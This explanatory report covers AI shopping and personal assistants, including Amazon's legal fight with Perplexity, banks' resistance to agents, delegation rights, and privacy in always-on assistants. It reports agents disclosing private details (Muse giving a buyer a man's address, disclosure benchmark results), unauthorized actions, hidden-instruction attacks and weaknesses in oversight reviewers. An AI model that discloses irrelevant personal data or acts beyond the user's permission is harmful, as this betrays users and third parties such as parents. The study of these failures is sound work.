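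Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, but the court left it in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court, where the case continues. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with how Perplexity's own servers worked. If Amazon can show that the servers worked differently from what the judges believed, its hacking claim could become stronger again.

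Amazon also started blocking Muse the evening before, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the agent's shopping options. So even after losing in court, Amazon could block an agent by technical means.

### The case for letting services refuse

Amazon argues that a business should be able to decide whether to deal with an outside company that sells its goods. Its spokesperson, quoted by Constantin, compared agents to food delivery apps and said such apps should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon's customers have agreed to its conditions of use, and Amazon says continued access by an unauthorized agent violates them.

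Amazon also objects on security grounds. It says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta hides the credentials from the agent, but a company that stores millions of people's passwords is still an attractive target for thieves, and a shop can't easily check how well the company protects them.

To a bank, a login from an unfamiliar data center at two in the morning is a sign of theft. If thousands of customers use agents that log in like that, the bank has to either block them or ignore a useful warning. US consumers reported $12.5 billion in fraud losses in 2024, up 25%, according to federal figures cited by American Banker. Those losses explain why banks don't want to weaken their defenses, though AI agents didn't cause them.

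Services have commercial reasons as well. Amazon complains that agents bypass the personalized parts of its shopping pages, which help it sell. Banks pay very little interest on many deposits, and 金融界's *花旗、美国银行限制AI代理访问客户账户* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives figures for what they could lose. The average US checking account pays 0.1% interest, while an agent could move idle cash to accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold about $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year.

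This is a reason to ask for evidence of the security concerns, though they may still be valid. In Amazon's case, the appeals court found the cybersecurity concerns unconvincing. It also gave little weight to the claim that customers would suffer because the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, according to Cooley. The court wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). A bank might persuade a court more easily, since the theft of a customer's balance is a much more concrete harm than a poor choice of product.

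### A conditional right to use an agent

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose a compromise. A customer would have the right to let an agent use powers she already has in her account, but only if the agent met a published safety standard. The service couldn't refuse an agent that met the standard merely for being automated. It could still turn away agents that didn't meet the standard, and suspend one that broke the rules, as long as it recorded its reasons and the agent's maker could appeal.

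The customer's permission would have to be explicit, limited to a task, and revocable. Permission to compare products wouldn't include permission to pay, and revoking access would stop any pending work. Some actions would need a separate confirmation even within a permitted task:

- sending money that can't be recalled;
- changing security settings;
- recovering the account;
- submitting anything legally binding;
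- deleting important data;
- writing to someone about medical or legal matters;
- sending messages or making transactions that significantly affect other people.

This is a good list for a bank. Security settings and account recovery belong on it because an agent that controls them can redirect every later confirmation to itself. The last item is harder to apply to an assistant that answers mail. For example, a piano teacher may not want to approve every rescheduled lesson, even though each change affects a family.

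Zhang and Xu support the idea with an economic model. If a service can ban agents whenever it likes, agent companies have less reason to invest in making them work well there. In a simulation loosely based on online shopping, these companies invested 47% of the ideal amount when the platform had full control and 94% under the certification system. Zhang and Xu chose the inputs to illustrate the argument, so these figures aren't estimates of real markets. Almost all the simulated benefit came from better and more useful agents, with the restored investment contributing $3.73 billion a year and lower risk $0.05 billion. Banks object mainly to the risk, so the model gives them little reason to change their minds.

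Much would depend on who certifies the agents. A bank knows its own systems best, but could set standards that only its own assistant meets. A government office would have no such motive, but might respond slowly to new kinds of attack. Zhang and Xu see advantages in independent auditors under public oversight, particularly where the service competes with the agents being certified.

They would also make the agent's company responsible for the loss when the agent goes beyond its permission. Under the current Regulation E, the customer may have to bear that loss first and then try to recover it from the company.

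### Confirmation that the bank controls

A service has to know that it is dealing with an agent before it can ask the customer. But an agent that identifies itself is easier to block, which gives its maker a reason to disguise it. A right to delegate could change this by requiring services to admit safe agents. Makers would then have less reason to disguise their agents, and services could send questions to the customer's phone.

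The bank is a good place for that check because it holds the money and can stop a transfer however the agent interprets its instructions. It also has a record of the exact amount and recipient, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's description.

The bank's incentives are less reliable. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a $2,000 transfer is wrong and an 80% chance that the teacher would notice if asked. Asking then saves an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × $2,000 = $16. The bank gains none of this if she bears the loss. If the bank bears it, the bank gains the full $16 while she puts up with the interruption, so it may ask about far smaller payments than she would like. It would help to let her set the amount above which the bank asks, subject to the bank's minimum protections, provided that the agent can't change the setting.

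Waiting for the customer's answer often costs little. If her assistant finds an account paying 4% for $6,000 that now earns 0.1%, moving the money would earn her about $234 more a year, so waiting eight hours until she wakes costs about 21 cents. If there is a 5% chance that she needs the money for a tax bill that week, a late payment would cost her $40, and she would catch the problem 90% of the time if asked, then asking saves an average of 0.05 × 0.9 × $40 = $1.80. The lost interest and the interruption, valued at 50 cents, total 71 cents. The assistant can do the research overnight with read-only access and leave the transfer for her to make at seven, using a password that only she knows.

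## What the agent reads, keeps and passes on: privacy in always-on assistants

A read-only bank connection keeps the assistant from moving the piano teacher's money, but the assistant can still see that she pays a psychologist every other Thursday. Most permission systems treat reading as safe. OpenAI's menu for connected apps has an option to allow all reading in advance, and Claude Code reads files without a check by its reviewer.

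### Why reading isn't harmless

When an agent reads an email, the mailbox doesn't change, but the information now exists in a second place, and the user can't undo that. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, as saying there is "no taking back" data that an agent has already seen. In his example, an agent with access to a credit card takes in the whole transaction history within seconds.

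Bagheri's example is worse than some cases, because an agent may open only the messages it needs. If the assistant has read 30 of the teacher's 10,000 emails, disconnecting it still keeps it from reading the other 9,970.

Reading more also gives an agent more to disclose by mistake later. Muse could give a buyer Matt Robb's address only because it had the address. An assistant that has never seen the psychologist's invoices can't mention them to a parent, even if it misunderstands a question or an attacker tricks it with a hidden instruction.

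Asking the teacher before reading each email would be impractical. At 50 cents per interruption, 200 emails a night would cost her $100, and she often couldn't judge a request without opening the email herself. She therefore has to decide when she connects the assistant what it may read.

### What Muse and dots can see

Muse and OpenAI's dots both run in the company's cloud, so the data they use goes there too. Muse needs to connect to email, calendar, financial, health and fitness, and smart home apps, according to SiliconANGLE. Sheasha also lists Instagram and Facebook, and writes that Muse can build its own connections to other services. Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps (Keverenge, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, 2026). In both products, the user chooses which apps to connect.

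| | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data goes | The user's virtual machine in Meta's cloud; "limited data" leaves it to run the model and monitor the service | A separate cloud computer for each dot |
| What the agent remembers | Details from conversations, including ones the user mentioned once | Context from ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams |
| How the user limits memory | Tells Muse to forget something | Turns off memory sharing with ChatGPT |
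| Use for training | Yes, unless the user opts out | Probably yes for individuals, unless the user opts out |
| Data the agent already has | The user can ask Muse to forget specific things | Turning off memory sharing doesn't delete it; the user can request deletion |

Meta also promises not to give its advertising systems users' conversations with Muse or the data on their virtual machines. This is a meaningful limit for a company that makes most of its money from advertising. But a Marketplace message that Muse sends also exists on Facebook, outside the virtual machine, and it isn't clear whether the promise covers that copy.

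David Singleton, the Muse executive who responded to Robb, has said that Meta's policy bars the company from accessing users' Muse data but that access remains technically possible. At launch in September, Meta promised a "Confidential VM" for later in the year, which would encrypt everything on the machine with a key that only the user holds. Meta doesn't appear to have released it by early December, so for now users depend on the policy.

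OpenAI uses hundreds of outside contractors to read anonymized ChatGPT conversations and evaluate its models, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that some sensitive information may remain visible. The report is about ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI may handle a dot's work differently. But email would be especially hard to anonymize. A neighbor could recognize the family in "he'll miss Thursday because his grandmother's funeral is at St Mark's", even though no family member is named.

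The training terms for dots are also inferred from OpenAI's wider policy. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company may train on content from its services for individuals, such as ChatGPT and Codex. Opting out applies to new conversations, so the teacher should do it before she connects her mailbox. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, written about an earlier ChatGPT agent, argues that OpenAI should ask people first instead of making them opt out.

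### What remains after the user disconnects

If the teacher disconnects her calendar, the assistant can't read new entries. What it has already learned may survive in several places:

- its memory;
- files it made, such as a timetable;
- the record of its actions;
- messages it has sent to other people;
- a model that the company trained on her conversations.

She can clear some of these herself, but nobody can take back the messages, and removing one person's details from a trained model is an unsolved problem.

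Meta's promises about memory and records may also conflict. Muse can "forget" specific things, but it also keeps a complete record of what it has done. Meta didn't say in its launch statement what happens to that record when the user asks Muse to forget something. If the teacher tells Muse to forget her psychologist, an old entry might still read "moved Sam's lesson because of therapy". Muse could also learn about the psychologist again the next morning if the teacher's calendar is still connected. A good "forget" button would therefore list every place where the information remains and offer to block its source.

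### People who never agreed

Meta's example of helpful memory is Muse remembering friends' dietary restrictions before it sends invitations to a dinner party. The guests would probably be pleased, but a dietary restriction can reveal an illness or a religion, and they shared that information with their host rather than with Meta.

The teacher's inbox contains much more of this, in emails from parents about custody arrangements, money trouble and a child's panic before exams. She can opt out of training, narrow the assistant's access or tell it to forget something, but the parents can't, and most don't know the assistant exists.

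This concern is easy to overstate. People have long known that a busy person may have a secretary who reads their mail, and email providers already scan messages for spam. A parent who asks to move a lesson wants an answer, and an assistant that reads the message to answer it does roughly what the parent had in mind. Parents have better reason to object if the assistant keeps a searchable memory of every family for years, or if a company trains a model on their messages. If the teacher's email signature mentioned that an AI assistant reads the studio's mail, parents could at least phone her instead.

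### A doctor's appointment and a work meeting

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy explains why one use of a message can be fine and another objectionable. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argues that each setting, such as a clinic, a school or a friendship, has norms about who may tell what to whom. Sharing information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting the information came from, so information isn't simply private or public.

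Later versions of the theory describe a flow of information by five elements: whose information it is, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and under what conditions it is shared. Suppose the piano teacher also works at a music school, and a colleague asks whether she can meet on Tuesday at three. Her assistant checks her calendar and finds an appointment at a cancer clinic at that time.

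| Element | The clinic confirms the appointment | The assistant tells the colleague about it |
|---|---|---|
| Whose information | The teacher's | The teacher's |
| Sender | The clinic | The assistant, in her name |
| Recipient | The teacher | A colleague |
| Type | Medical | Medical |
| Condition | In confidence, for her care | None |

The information is the same, but the sender, recipient and condition have changed. The colleague only needs to know that three o'clock is impossible, so the assistant should write, "Tuesday at three doesn't work. Would Wednesday at four suit you?" But if her sister is driving her to the clinic, the assistant can reasonably send the sister the time and address. A filter that blocks the word "clinic" in every message would wrongly block that one.

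An assistant can also reveal the secret without naming it. For example, replying "She isn't free on any Tuesday until March" suggests a course of treatment. Offering two or three open times is safer than listing the busy ones.

The theory is less helpful where norms haven't settled yet, as with AI assistants. Nissenbaum treats a departure from established norms as suspect but allows that it may be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better. Parents who now wait three days for a reply could reasonably welcome or dislike an assistant that reads their messages and answers within a minute.

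It also shows that a check-in isn't always enough. If the teacher wants her colleague to know about the clinic, her approval is enough, because the information is hers. But her approval doesn't make it acceptable for the assistant to tell one family about another child's panic attacks.

### Tests of what agents disclose

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether web-browsing agents withhold sensitive details that are irrelevant to a task. The agents attempted 246 tasks on working copies of a shop, a discussion forum and a code-sharing site. Each task came with background material that mixed what the agent needed with sensitive details it didn't. For example, an agent might have to write a post using a conversation that also mentioned somebody's health. The agent failed the privacy test if it used a sensitive detail that the task didn't require.

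Agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude models all disclosed such details, even though nobody had attacked them or asked for the information. Instructions to avoid unnecessary disclosure reduced these disclosures but didn't eliminate them. The researchers also found that asking models questions about privacy gave a less realistic picture than watching them work. Similarly, Pochampally's models asked for permission less often when acting than when judging.

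An always-on assistant also carries information from one job to the next. In *CIMemories* (2025), Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues gave models the memories of invented users, with more than 100 personal details each. A detail could be essential for one task and inappropriate to reveal in another. The worst model revealed up to 69% of the details it should have withheld. GPT-5's total rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times.

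That accumulation is the most worrying result for the piano teacher, whose assistant might write 40 messages in two nights. She would learn little from a short trial about what the assistant will have revealed by the end of the term. Instructing models to protect privacy didn't solve the problem, because they tended to share either everything or nothing.

Both tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at this. But AuthorizationBench tested GPT-5.6 Sol and other 2026 models, and most weren't clearly more careful when an action would do direct harm. The benchmark's unauthorized actions included exposing private data, but it doesn't report a separate rate for needless disclosure, so we can't tell from it how much models have improved since AgentDAM.

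Users' worries don't perfectly match the risk either. *Autonomy Matters* (2025) describes a 450-person experiment that varied how much an agent could do alone (nothing, an intermediate amount or everything) and how it used personal information. When the agent personalized its work without regard to people's privacy preferences, they became more concerned, trusted it less and were less willing to use it. These effects were weaker with intermediate autonomy than at either extreme.

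This is a reason to let users share control with the agent, but the experiment measured how people felt, not what an agent disclosed. Someone who approves each outgoing message may feel safer even though the agent has read just as much of her mail.

### What the UK regulator expects

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, said in an early report on agentic AI in January 2026 that organizations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of agents they develop, deploy or integrate.

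UK law limits organizations to the personal data they need for a stated purpose. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* points out that it is hard to say what data an agent needs when its job is open-ended. "Answer the parents who wrote today" requires reading a few messages, but "help me run my life" could justify reading everything. The ICO also warns against keeping information "just because it might be useful in the future", according to the law firm Wiggin. That warning is hard to reconcile with an assistant whose selling point is remembering what the user mentioned once.

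Agents can also create personal information that nobody gave them. An assistant may infer from three Tuesday appointments that the teacher is seriously ill. Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026) describes how such an inference, if wrong, can spread to other tools, databases and agents. It also predicts that organizations will have trouble finding or correcting one person's data in such a system. If Sam's mother asked what the studio held about her son, the teacher would have to search her mailbox and the assistant's memory, files and logs.

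In the UK, a person who uses an assistant only for private or family matters generally has no duties under data protection law, but a piano studio is a business. In *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, Heaton (2026) tells businesses that most of the responsibility is theirs, not the toolmaker's. The teacher might therefore be responsible for how her assistant handles the parents' messages, although she can see much less of what happens to them than Meta or OpenAI can. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, the January report's chapter on risks, says it is essential to identify the data controllers, who decide why and how to use the data.

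AI developers also have duties. On October 8, the ICO announced that ten of them, including Meta and OpenAI, had changed how they handle personal data or committed to do so. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) quotes the ICO's Richard Nevinson as saying that autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO then collected evidence on agents until November 20.

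Before Muse launched in the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) told Meta that "users and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) doesn't explain how someone who has never used Muse could do that. A parent, for example, would need to know that their child's teacher uses it and have some way to ask Meta what data it holds.

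Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. On December 2 the ICO said OpenAI had agreed to one for dots, according to KBY Technologies' *ICO Says OpenAI Agreed to Voluntary Monitoring of Dots*, which describes the scheme as lighter than it sounds. The scheme may help the regulator spot problems early, but a parent who wants a child's details deleted still has to rely on existing legal rights.

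### How oversight creates more copies

Most safeguards against a misbehaving agent need access to the same information as the agent. Suppose a mother writes to a teacher that her daughter will be in the hospital and miss lessons. The model behind the teacher's AI assistant reads the message and drafts a reply. In Muse, separate safety models inspect the main model's inputs and outputs, as Sheasha explains, and Sentinel checks whatever leaves the machine. The activity record may describe the exchange. If the assistant asks for approval, the request may also show the daughter's illness on the teacher's phone.

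| Safeguard | What it may copy | How to reduce the exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic reviewer | The message and the draft reply | Discard both after the decision |
| Activity log | The full text of what the agent read and wrote | Delete the text early and keep a short entry |
| Approval request | The reply, the recipient and related records | Show the details only after the user unlocks the phone |
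| Human review by the company | Selected conversations | Exclude connected accounts unless the user reports a problem |

Showing a reviewer less can make it worse at catching mistakes. Claude Code's reviewer doesn't receive the results of commands, which also keeps private file contents away from it. But Yang and colleagues found that reviewers missed far more wrongful cancellations without those results. It is usually better to let the reviewer see what it needs and then delete that data. This adds little risk if the reviewer runs on the same machine and stores nothing, but much more if it sends the text to another company for storage.

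Approval requests can also expose private information. A notification reading "Send the oncology appointment to your sister?" can appear on a locked phone in the middle of a lesson. The notification can say only that the assistant has a question, and the full request can appear once the phone is unlocked. The approval screen itself should keep its details, because Kodathala and colleagues' simulated approver accepted more harmful actions when it saw fewer of them.

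### How long to keep the record

Logs are harder, because people need them long after the event. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mother's email exists in five copies, each copy has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year, and a leak would do $1,000 of harm to the family. The expected harm from keeping all five for a year is 5 × 0.001 × $1,000 = $5. Deleting them after 30 days cuts that to about 41 cents. A year of mail contains thousands of messages, so the difference adds up.

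However, the median incident in the record that Vogel cites took 70 days to discover. If logs were kept for 30 days, at least half of those incidents would have been discovered after the evidence had been deleted.

It would be better to keep different parts of the log for different periods. The software could delete the text after 30 days but keep the time, the recipient, the type of action and a digest of the text for a year. If somebody later disputes an email, the software can compute the digest of the copy in the teacher's sent folder and check whether it matches the one in the log. Before computing the digest of short, predictable text such as a phone number, the software should mix in a secret random value, or a thief could find the number by trying every possibility.

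Even a short log entry can reveal too much. For example, "Sent a message to the children's cancer ward" reveals most of the sensitive information in the message, so the log itself needs encryption and limits on who can open it.

### Protecting data from the company

*OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which is meant to let OpenAI check a customer's data for risky activity in real time and discard it immediately. OpenAI previewed it in August for enterprise customers, which wouldn't include a piano teacher with a personal account. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads this kind of work at OpenAI, calls it an open area of exploration. A system that keeps no data probably can't detect a pattern that develops over several days, such as an assistant giving away one pupil's phone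 number each night for nine nights.

Meta's promised encrypted machine would keep even Meta out. *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a related system that Meta has already built. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that shields data from the computer's operator while software is working on it. For Muse, the protection would also have to cover any outside computer that runs the model, since Muse currently sends some data off the virtual machine for that purpose.

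This kind of encryption would protect the parents' messages from curious employees and from many thieves. It would also make it harder for Meta to investigate a complaint like Robb's, unless the user chose to share the records. And it wouldn't stop Muse from giving a buyer an address, because Muse has to read the data to do its job.

### Reading less in the first place

The most dependable protection is to keep irrelevant information away from the agent. For the work meeting, the assistant needs only free and busy times, which don't reveal the clinic. Mail is harder to divide, but the teacher could give the studio its own email address and connect only that mailbox. Her psychologist's invoices and her own medical letters would then not reach the assistant's memory, the reviewers or the logs.

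The parents' messages would still be in there. The software could label each fact in them with its source, much as the Cumulative Consent Ledger marks files, and stop details from one family's email from being sent to another family. It would sometimes block a harmless message, such as a note telling two sisters' parents about a shared lesson. It would also miss details that the model had reworded, unless the labels were carried over to the new wording.

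The assistant could also store less. It needs a record that the daughter won't come to lessons until February, so that it can offer the slot to someone else, but it doesn't need to store the reason.
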